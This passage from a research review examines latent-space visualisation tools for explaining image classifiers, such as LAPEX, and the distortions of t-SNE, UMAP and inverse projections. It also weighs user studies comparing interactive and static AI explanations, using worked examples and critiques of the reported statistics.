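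The figure of nine participants is less precise than it looks, because each participant used a different dataset with each version and so compared different regions of different maps. The paper doesn't report how many people ranked the empty region lower with LAPEX, and some would have changed their ranking anyway. The effect is probably real, though its size is unclear, since one participant explicitly changed the order because of the grid, and most people who used a generated display for this task said it had supported their answer.

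Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend several remedies:

- making generated images look different from real ones;
- showing how many real images are nearby, or how far away the nearest one is;
- adding estimates of uncertainty and of how reliable a reconstruction is;
- keeping users within regions that the data supports.

They tested none of these. Labels alone may not be enough, because the grid's help text already stated in bold that its images "have been generated". LAPEX also showed the nearest real images, though apparently not how far away they were. On the fashion map, that distance should be calculated from all 16 latent coordinates, since an image that looks close on the map may be far in the other directions.

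Uncertainty estimates have limits too. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores next to a classifier's predictions for blood cells, but still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explanations of the uncertainty then lowered their confidence in some of the wrong predictions. The study had no comparison group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped, but they didn't prevent over-reliance. The safest remedy may be to leave a map cell blank when no real image is near it, although users then couldn't explore that region.

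### What else differed between the two maps

Users of the baseline, which the researchers call static, could still pan, zoom, hover over dots and switch groups of points on and off. Both versions were therefore interactive in the usual sense, and the study compared looking up existing images with generating new ones.

The maps also arranged images differently. The static version used the classifier's output, which groups images by prediction, while LAPEX used the information the VAE needs to reconstruct them. The help text said a point's position reflected an image's features "as understood by the model", which is true of the static map but not of LAPEX's, because the VAE was trained without the classifier.

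| | Static version | LAPEX |
|---|---|---|
| Source of positions | Classifier's output layer | VAE trained on the images |
| Method of flattening | t-SNE | None for digits, PCA for fashion |
| Image shown for a dot | Original | Reconstruction |
| New images | No | Yes |

Not all of these differences were necessary. Vanbrabant and colleagues argue that they come with the methods, because only a generative model can produce new images and t-SNE has no inverse. But the researchers could have used the LAPEX map in both conditions and removed the generated images from one, which would have isolated the effect they were most interested in. Other methods can also learn an inverse for a two-dimensional map. According to *LCIP* (2026), people already use such methods to analyse classifiers, though current ones reach only a fixed surface within the data space. The LAPEX grid for fashion has a similar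 limitation.

These differences matter most for the boundary task, where the greater confidence with the static map could come from its source, from t-SNE or from both. They affect the counterfactual result less, because the static version did not show a coat turning into a bag, and participants said that the morphing helped.

### Where the guidelines go beyond the tests

Vanbrabant and colleagues draw seven guidelines from the study, some of which follow from it fairly directly. They recommend keeping real images on the map as anchors, since participants used the dots more than anything else and rated them highly. They also recommend starting with a simple overview, because several people found the triangles confusing or didn't see what they added to the grid. One participant called the triangles "too much", though another said they created order in the chaos.

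The guideline on boundaries is less well supported. It states that participants performed better on the boundary task with the static version, but the results section reports no significant difference and gives no scores. The evidence shows only that half of the participants felt more confident with the static map. This result better fits the same guideline's warning that the clear clusters of t-SNE can lead to overconfidence.

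Another guideline recommends offering all the generative features by default. The researchers support this with the order effect and the fact that people used the grid to decide which regions to trust. Elsewhere they describe this use of the grid as a failure, because it led people to trust generated images over real ones. That behaviour can't count in favour of showing the grid by default, at least until someone has tested the warnings.

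The researchers also guarantee that interpolations between existing images stay in a relevant part of the data, but contradict this in their discussion of limitations, where they correctly write that it is not guaranteed. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) gives an example from a VAE trained on recordings of human movement. Straight lines through its latent space led to bodies with shrunken shoulders and limbs that passed through each other, while paths that curved with the data gave realistic poses.

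Even a valid guarantee for existing images wouldn't cover the slider, which connects two grid cells that may not be near any real image. Yet participants found the slider among the most useful tools for counterfactuals. As a precaution, a user could choose end points next to real images and check whether the images in between look plausible.

After the study, Vanbrabant and colleagues added views for comparing selected classes, because six participants had asked for something more specific than a map of all ten. Instead of PCA, these views use the two latent dimensions that change images of the selected classes most, chosen with an SSIM ranking like the one in the Identikit Game. In an example with T-shirts and trousers, most of the remaining overlap consists of ambiguous images, such as very narrow T-shirts. The researchers think the triangles benefit most, but haven't tested the new views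 with users.

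## What a two-dimensional map leaves out or distorts

The LAPEX fashion map reduces 16 latent coordinates to two, which can mislead a user about which instances are similar. Instances that are close on the map may be far apart in latent space (false neighbours), and instances that are close in latent space may be far apart on the map (missing neighbours), like Alaska and eastern Siberia on a world map. When a tool turns a map location back into an instance, the two coordinates aren't enough to recover the information lost in the projection.

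### One colour where there are two classes

Suppose a latent space has three coordinates and the map drops the third. To turn a location on the map back into a latent point, the tool sets the third coordinate to 0. The classifier predicts red if the third coordinate is above 0 and blue otherwise.

| Latent point | Prediction | Place on the map | Point returned | Colour shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
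| (0, 0, 2) | Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | Blue |
| (0, 0, −2) | Blue | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | Blue |

The two points are four units apart in latent space but share one spot on the map, so they are false neighbours. The tool returns a third point, two units from each, and colours the spot blue. It does the same everywhere else, so the whole map is blue and the classifier's boundary never appears. A user who inspected only the background would conclude that the classifier never predicts red. Plotting the real instances as dots coloured by their predictions would reveal the problem, unless one dot covered the other.

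If the classifier used the first coordinate instead, the same map would show its boundary exactly. How misleading the map is therefore depends on whether the classifier relies on what the map drops. PCA drops the directions in which the instances vary least, and a classifier may well rely on one of those.

PCA never moves two points further apart, but true neighbours can still be missing from a point's list of nearest neighbours because false neighbours rank above them. t-SNE and UMAP can also move true neighbours apart.

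### What t-SNE and UMAP maps can't show

No projection method can avoid these errors in general. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that, for almost every possible pattern of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points further away grows with the number of points, so two or three eventually aren't enough. For ordinary flat space, the paper cites an earlier theorem that nearly all patterns among n points need at least n/15 dimensions, or 67 for 1,000 points. These results treat all patterns as equally likely, but real images are more orderly. They show that no method can guarantee an accurate map for every dataset, but they don't show how inaccurate any particular map is.

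t-SNE has a more specific weakness, which Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, derive from its formula. In the original space, the probability that t-SNE assigns to point j as a neighbour of point i is

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the points, σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood and the sum runs over all points except i. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. The probabilities stay the same, and so do the maps that t-SNE can produce.

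A t-SNE map can correctly show which instances are nearest to each other and still misrepresent how distinct the groups are. For example, if points are 1 apart within each of two groups and 3 apart between them, adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score, which here is the difference between the two distances divided by the larger one, falls from 0.67 to 0.04. The groups have almost merged, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues made such a version of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. It kept the order of each point's neighbours, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

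They also proved that t-SNE can't place one point far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. Someone checking a classifier may therefore mistake a highly unusual instance for an ordinary member of a class.

### How often people misread these maps

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. From earlier benchmarks and user studies, they concluded that both methods are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They considered PCA and multidimensional scaling (which tries to preserve all distances) better for judging distances, cluster density and how well classes separate. The reviewed papers often used an unsuitable method for judging distances or densities, but mostly used a suitable one for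 finding neighbours or clusters.

Researchers often use such maps to show how a classifier tells classes apart, so judging class separation is the task closest to this report's subject. t-SNE and UMAP show reasonably well whether classes mix, but they exaggerate the gaps between them. A t-SNE map may also help users spot points that don't belong to a cluster, but given the proof by Bergam and colleagues, it can't show how extreme those points are.

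Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups. Anyone who chooses settings to separate the groups can't treat the separation as a discovery. Among the reviewed papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method.

The review shows that unsuitable choices are common, but it doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong. The reviewers judged suitability mainly by the method's name, because hardly any papers reported their settings. By the same standard, about half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also unsuitable, so switching methods isn't enough if users don't know what each one preserves.

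### The surface that an inverse projection reaches

Researchers call a coloured background like LAPEX's grid a decision map. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that the instances these maps can show all lie on something like a surface, no matter how many dimensions the data have.

*Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, compared six methods. They first used a flower dataset with three measurements so they could draw the maps' surfaces and the true boundaries of six classifiers in three dimensions. They found that a boundary on a map is the line where the map's surface cuts through the classifier's boundary.

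If the surface is crumpled, the boundary on the map can be jagged even when the true boundary is smooth. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but two of the methods, DeepView and iLAMP, drew complicated boundaries for it. The maps also left out real complexity. A decision tree assigned two separate regions to the same class, and none of the six maps showed both.

For data with more dimensions, Wang and Telea estimated the intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary locally. They took the 120 nearest neighbours of each point, ran PCA on them and counted the directions that accounted for at least 1% of the variation. They then projected the instances to two dimensions, mapped them back to the original space and estimated the intrinsic dimensionality again. DBM and SDBM, two of the methods in the table, use neural networks to map the instances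 back, while DeepView uses a modified UMAP.

| Dataset | Original data | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters, 30 dimensions | 29.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Movement recorded by smartphones | 24.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 20.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

These figures are for real instances, where the methods do best. Across the whole map, the estimate for DBM and SDBM was 2 almost everywhere, and DeepView averaged about 2.5. Two other methods return every real instance exactly, but they also produced surfaces between instances. The sixth method had high estimates only because it added random noise, and it made images of digits look like static.

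A VAE with two latent coordinates, like LAPEX's for digits, needs no projection, but its map still leaves out information and introduces distortion. The encoder loses information when it reduces each image to two coordinates, and the decoder turns the flat plane into a surface within a 784-dimensional pixel space.

Wang and Telea still support decision maps, and recommend the methods with smoother surfaces (DBM, SDBM and UMAP+RBF) because their maps are more predictable and easier to interpret. They also think these maps better show how a classifier extrapolates beyond its training data. This is reasonable advice for someone who remembers that the map is a single slice. However, Wang and Telea judged usefulness by looking at the maps, and did not test whether users drew better conclusions from the smoother ones.

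### Moving the surface

In 2026 the group published *LCIP*, a method that lets users move the surface. A neural network learns a code of 16 numbers for the information that the projection loses. The user picks a location on the map and a real instance as a target, then uses a slider to change the code:

new code = z + a K (z_target − z_source)

Here z is the code at any location on the map, z_source is the code at the chosen location and z_target is the target's code. The slider sets the value of a. K is 1 at the chosen location and shrinks with distance, so the surface bends towards the target around that location and barely moves far from it.

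In the three-coordinate example, the code would ideally hold the missing third coordinate. With (0, 0, 2) as the target, moving the slider from 0 to 1 would change the central point from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2) and its colour from blue to red, revealing the class that the original map did not show.

The researchers tested LCIP on digits, clothing, smartphone recordings and animal faces, using t-SNE and UMAP. Without the slider, its output had an intrinsic dimensionality of about 2, as with earlier methods. Sweeping the slider towards one target raised this to about 3, which is an improvement, but digits vary in about 20 directions by the earlier estimate. The researchers expect more targets to add more dimensions, but didn't measure this. The user also has to guess which target is worth trying.

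The researchers support using inverse projections to generate and blend images, add training data and examine a classifier around chosen instances. They caution that a fixed decision map may not accurately show how the classifier behaves. Their evidence is strongest for images. In a study with 15 people, participants could not reliably tell generated animal faces from real ones, and all of them transferred a smile from one dog to another. The participants were not asked to explain a classifier, and the only decision map the researchers explored with LCIP used synthetic three-dimensional data.

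### Checks that a tool can show

Jeon and colleagues recommend marking the points that a projection has placed badly. t-viSNE, a tool that Chatzimparmpas (2020), in *t-viSNE*, presents, lets users inspect how well a t-SNE map preserves distances and neighbourhoods. The usual measure of false neighbours is trustworthiness, which Venna and Kaski introduced:

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

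The tool checks the k nearest neighbours of each of the n instances. For instance i, the inner sum covers every j that is among the k nearest on the map but not in latent space, and r(i, j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in latent space. If k is 10 and the 40th nearest instance in latent space is among the ten nearest on the map, the penalty is 30. A score of 1 means the map has no false neighbours.

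Continuity measures missing neighbours with the same formula, except that the inner sum covers instances that are among the k nearest in latent space but not on the map, and the rank comes from the map.

A map can score high even if it shows a false neighbour for every instance. If a map has 1,000 instances, k is 10, and one of the ten neighbours shown for each instance is really its 500th nearest, the penalties add up to 490,000, but trustworthiness is still 0.95. A tool should therefore show the errors around the selected instance as well as the map's average. Both measures use only ranks, so they would give the same scores to the real cells and to the impostor that Bergam and colleagues built. Neither measure evaluates the generated instances in the gaps.

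For those gaps, a tool can show the distance to the nearest real instance:

D(p) = minᵢ ‖g(p) − zᵢ‖

Here g(p) is the latent point that the tool returns for map location p, and zᵢ is the latent position of real instance i. At the centre of the blue map, D is 2, although two real instances appear to be exactly there. Interpreting D requires a scale, such as the typical distance between real neighbours. Even a small D doesn't guarantee that the classifier gives the generated instance and the real one the same prediction, because a boundary can lie between them. It also doesn't guarantee that the decoder has produced a good image.

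The most direct check on the classifier is the label agreement that Vanbrabant and colleagues measured for their VAEs, extended to the round trip through the map:

A = (number of instances for which f(xᵢ) = f(x̂ᵢ)) / n

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is a real instance and x̂ᵢ is the version decoded from its position on the map. In the example, A is 50% because the classifier predicts blue for the decoded version of the red instance. The tool has to decode from the two map coordinates. Decoding from all three latent coordinates would preserve both predictions and make A 100%, which would hide the loss caused by dropping to two dimensions.

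A useless map can also have high agreement with the classifier. If the classifier labels 95 of 100 instances blue, an entirely blue map matches 95% of its labels, so the tool should report the agreement rate for each class. Even then, the check covers only real instances and misses the changes in SHAP values that ShapGAP measures.

### Using a map to raise hypotheses

Defenders of these maps can accept these limitations and reply that a map only has to suggest ideas, which the user then tests on real instances. Vanbrabant and colleagues describe LAPEX as a source of hypotheses, not a literal picture of decision boundaries. Despite its title, Irizarry's *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024) calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) adds that users should always test what they find by experiment.

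A user can best check an idea suggested by the map with a test that doesn't rely on the map. Suppose the map suggests that the classifier mistakes coats for shirts when the sleeves are hard to see. The user could collect real coats that weren't used to make the map, some with clearly visible sleeves and some without, but otherwise similar in shape. If the classifier calls both groups shirts equally often, the user should drop the idea. Looking for more examples in the same part of the map would be a much weaker test, because the same distortion could affect those examples too.

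*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business frequently use projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore. The reply also fails for a region with no real instances, because a hypothesis about that region remains untested if nobody can obtain a suitable instance. Participants in the LAPEX study nevertheless trusted the images generated for such regions.

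Testing also cannot make up for hypotheses that the map never suggests. Running real instances through the classifier would quickly disprove the idea that it never predicts red, but the blue map would not show that the third coordinate was responsible. A user could start with the real instances whose predictions differ from the map's colour at their position, and compare their original features with those of nearby instances whose predictions match it.

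## Experiments comparing interactive with static explanations

The main argument for interactive explanations is that people can test an idea about a classifier more easily if they can change an instance and run the classifier again. Few studies of latent-space tools isolate the effect of interactivity. For example, people explained counterfactuals better with LAPEX than with the static map, but the two maps also arranged the images differently. Studies of other kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps and lists of feature weights, have compared interactive and static versions more directly.

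### Twelve mock-ups of bird explanations

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people three types of explanation for a bird classifier. One was a heatmap of important pixels, another was a bar chart of named concepts such as "wings", and the third highlighted regions that resembled parts of training images. Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones. In the filtering version, a slider hid the less important parts of the explanation. In the overlay version, pointing at the explanation showed the name or location of a part of the bird. In the counterfactual version, people could use six menus to change the bird, for example from a red wing to a blue one, and see the updated prediction and explanation.

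The participants all had academic or research affiliations, but their knowledge of birds and machine learning varied. They had about two minutes with each of the 12 versions, then named the parts of the bird that the explanation showed as most and least important.

Overlays were the most popular version. Participants preferred them to both the static and the counterfactual versions, and found it easier to connect pixels with parts of the bird with overlays. Twelve said that filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. Twenty participants found counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, but 12 found them overwhelming and 11 had trouble working out which edit had caused which change. Sixteen participants were confused by the static bar chart, and six learned to read it more accurately by editing the bird and watching the bars.

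The study can't show whether interactivity improved anyone's understanding of a classifier, because the explanations were mock-ups and the researchers didn't test whether participants could predict what a real model would do. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model also did not differ significantly between versions. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that the versions weren't directly comparable, since the heatmap with a filter lacked the colour gradient of the static one.

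### Why acting on a model might teach more than reading about it

The usual argument for interactivity depends on users forming hypotheses about what the model relies on, choosing tests that could prove those hypotheses wrong, and reading the results correctly. A user who does all three can answer questions that the designer of a static explanation didn't anticipate, but one who fails at any of them may spend longer with the tool and learn nothing, or become more confident in a mistake.

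In the bird study, participants were quite systematic in their choice of tests. In 61 of the 72 trials with counterfactuals, they changed one part of the bird at a time and restored it before trying another. This is a good way to find a single cause, but it misses causes that can stand in for each other. Suppose a classifier predicts a cardinal if either the wing or the crest is red:

| Wing | Crest | Prediction |
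|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Cardinal |
| Blue | Red | Cardinal |
| Red | Blue | Cardinal |
| Blue | Blue | Blue jay |

Someone who starts with the red bird and changes one part at a time never sees the prediction change and may conclude that neither colour matters. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest limiting users to one edit at a time. That would make individual effects clearer, but users could not discover this rule. With six menus, there are only 15 pairs of edits, so a tool could try them all and point out any that change the prediction.

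In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to expect a benefit. They cite the generation effect, the finding that people learn material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. If this applies to explanations, editing them could help even users who test hypotheses badly.

### An admissions algorithm that people could edit

The best evidence that interactivity improves understanding comes from *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built a linear model that used 15 attributes to sort applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". They recruited 199 participants on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to five groups. Two groups could change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, while two others could only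 browse a fixed set of applicants. Within each pair, one group also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. The fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

Participants then took a 12-question quiz in which they predicted decisions, chose the change that would help an applicant most, and said what would happen if an unnamed attribute increased. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes because most people would guess that better grades help, even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm. The averages below are derived from the study's regression results. Participants also rated their understanding and trust on seven-point scales.

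| Group | Quiz score | Rated understanding | Trust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Static with bar chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Interactive with bar chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity added about two correct answers, which seems slightly too high. Their figure of 2.06 is the difference between the interactive group without a bar chart and a baseline of 4.88. That baseline is close to the average of the matching static group and the group that saw only a list. Comparing each interactive group with its static counterpart gives a gain of 1.8 answers without the bar chart and 1.5 with it. This is still a substantial improvement, but participants needed more than four extra minutes to achieve it. Trust did not differ significantly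 between the groups, so people can understand an algorithm better without trusting it more.

How much participants learned is less clear. Cheng and colleagues say they measured the time participants spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", which suggests that the interface was available during the quiz. If so, people in the interactive groups could have entered an applicant from a question and read off the decision. The static groups also saw fewer examples, because the interactive groups could create as many as they liked. Researchers could separate the benefit of interacting from that of seeing more examples by showing a third group recordings of the interactive users' edits.

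The result supports all three premises for a linear model, but linear models are unusually easy to investigate. Each attribute changes the score by the same amount per unit, whatever the values of the other attributes, so a user can learn almost everything by changing one attribute at a time. This strategy fails when features interact, as in the example of the red wing and crest.

### More useful in people's eyes, but no better decisions

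Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, measured participants' decisions in three prediction tasks: whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which of five professions a short biography described. Each task had 1,296 participants, divided into six groups. The static explanation showed the AI's prediction and coloured the important features or words. The interactive one also listed the weights of these features or words and let people edit a defendant's record or delete words from a biography to see how the prediction changed.

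Some groups had the explanations only during training and then made their predictions without help. Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones, whether or not people kept the tool after training. They also didn't make people less likely to agree with wrong predictions. People were more likely to call the AI's help useful when it was interactive in the two tasks about defendants, but not in the task with biographies. The median participant took 12 minutes in the interactive conditions and 7 minutes in the others.

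These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who tested understanding instead of decisions. The model for pretrial release was right about 68% of the time on defendants like those in its training data, and about 55% of the time on younger defendants, whom the researchers had left out of training. Someone who understood this model perfectly would know what it would predict, but might be no better at predicting what a defendant would do.

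A pilot study with 15 people gives more direct evidence on the premises. Some participants hardly used the interactive controls, while others played with them for a long time. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues added a video example and a reminder before the main experiment, so missing instructions alone can't explain the lack of benefit there. Other participants drew broad conclusions from a few features. One noticed that the AI predicted that defendants who had previously failed to appear in court would violate their terms, then disagreed with it about a later defendant without weighing the remaining features. This participant misread the results, and more examples won't fix that problem if people keep looking at the same feature.

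In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the tasks about defendants which three features had most influenced their own predictions. Those who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence in one task, and race and sex in the other. The researchers warn that interactivity may reinforce human biases, which is a reasonable concern, but the evidence is weak. People were describing their own decisions, and they could have known exactly which features the model used and still relied on others. The researchers also judged importance by how strongly each feature correlated with the true outcome, and by that standard race was among the three most important features in the task where more people named it.

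### Telling a classifier where to look

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested an image classifier whose predictions are explained with neighbouring training images. This makes the study more relevant to latent-space tools. The classifier finds the 50 training images most similar to a photograph of a bird, divides the photograph into a grid of 49 patches and compares them with patches in the training images. It then shows five training images of the predicted species, with the matching patches marked. In the interactive version, users could also choose which patches the classifier compared and see its new prediction.

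The 18 participants, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 judgements about whether the classifier's original prediction was right. The classifier had misclassified half of the photographs in the pool. Participants were right 72.7% of the time with the static version and 73.6% with the interactive one. They caught about 60% of wrong predictions with either version. The study was too small to rule out a difference of several points in either direction, but the results don't suggest a large benefit. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether participants had learned what made the classifier change its prediction, and they don't report time or trust.

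The results of the interactive version depended on what happened when people chose new patches:

| Original prediction | After choosing new patches | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right species | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 65.4% |

Participants seem to have treated a stable prediction as a sign that it was right. This was sensible, since the percentages imply that roughly three quarters of the correct predictions stayed the same, compared with probably fewer than half of the wrong ones. But stability was an unreliable clue, because a classifier can make the same mistake on every variation of an input. When a wrong prediction stayed the same, participants accepted it almost half the time.

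Participants also tried new patches only 1.93 times per photograph on average, out of an enormous number of possible selections. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the birds were already large and clear, so the classifier seldom needed help finding them. If so, even a well-chosen test might reveal little. The researchers think the tool would do better on cluttered scenes, but they haven't tested this.

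### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. Three later experiments have not settled this question, partly because each changed something else along with interactivity.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanation. Another used a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a form for trying out changes to the application. The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation through chatbots, one of which ran on a large language model. The table leaves out one group, whose chatbot asked people to compare their own reasons with the AI's.

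| Explanation | Final accuracy | Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 |
| Chatbot with set questions | 67% | 23% | 52 |
| Chatbot with a language model | 63% | 11% | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with any of the interactive tools gave up correct answers far more often than people without one. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. That would mean participants misread the results, but the researchers didn't test for it directly. The study also didn't include static explanations, which can increase over-reliance too, so interactivity may not be the cause.

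The abstract says that the chatbots led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the hypothesis tests found no significant improvement. On the objective measure, the group with the language model did worse than the other groups with explanations. That measure compared the three features people said they had used with the features that had the largest SHAP values. Like the survey question in Liu and colleagues' study, it shows whether people decided the same way as the model, not whether they knew how it decided.

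*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported more favourable results for interactive explanations. In the study, 125 students checked a language model's solutions to maths problems. One group read ordinary text, and three groups stepped through the solutions as highlighted text, lines of code or a diagram. The text group judged 73.5% of solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% to 85.6% for the other groups. But nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 90%. A better measure is how often students found the faulty step, which was 66.1% with text and 79.3% to 85.2% with the interactive formats. The time students took did not differ significantly between text and any of the interactive formats.

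These figures suggest that the new formats helped, though Zhou and colleagues print the same test statistic for three different outcomes, so at least some of the reported tests must be wrong. The interactive formats also added colours, a summary of the problem and a new layout, any of which could have helped without interaction. The students moved through a fixed solution rather than changing an input to see how a model would respond. The experiment therefore supports letting people control the pace of an explanation, but doesn't show whether they can choose informative tests.

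In a study of 43 people by Chen and colleagues, participants understood an AI better when they could edit its decision rules than when they could only read them. This fits the generation effect, but the edits changed the AI itself, so people may have understood it better because they had written part of it. A user who moves through the latent space of a fixed classifier doesn't have that advantage.

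In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, most of the 14 students preferred rules based on their own reasoning, even when the suggested rules were more accurate. The students had plenty of hypotheses, which supports the first premise, but were reluctant to give them up. They also had trouble choosing numerical thresholds and often asked for help. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users of counterfactuals may similarly keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believe.

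### From named features to latent space

The gain that Cheng and colleagues found is the least likely to carry over to latent-space tools. Their participants changed familiar attributes one at a time, and the algorithm responded directly to each change. Latent sliders often have no names and change several attributes at once, and the decoder adds errors. Latent-space tools could make the changes easier to follow by listing what is different in the decoded instance, as Panigrahi and colleagues' overlays did for parts of a bird.

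The difficulty of choosing tests probably carries over more readily to exploring a latent space. The medical students in the heartbeat study often couldn't think of an edit to try, and adding the editor didn't make participants less likely to accept wrong predictions. A map helps somewhat by showing where the predicted class changes, which suggests where to look. But it can also encourage the mistake that Nguyen and colleagues' participants made. A large area of one colour means the prediction stays the same through many changes, and users may take this as evidence that the prediction is right. To check, they would need real instances from that area with known true labels.
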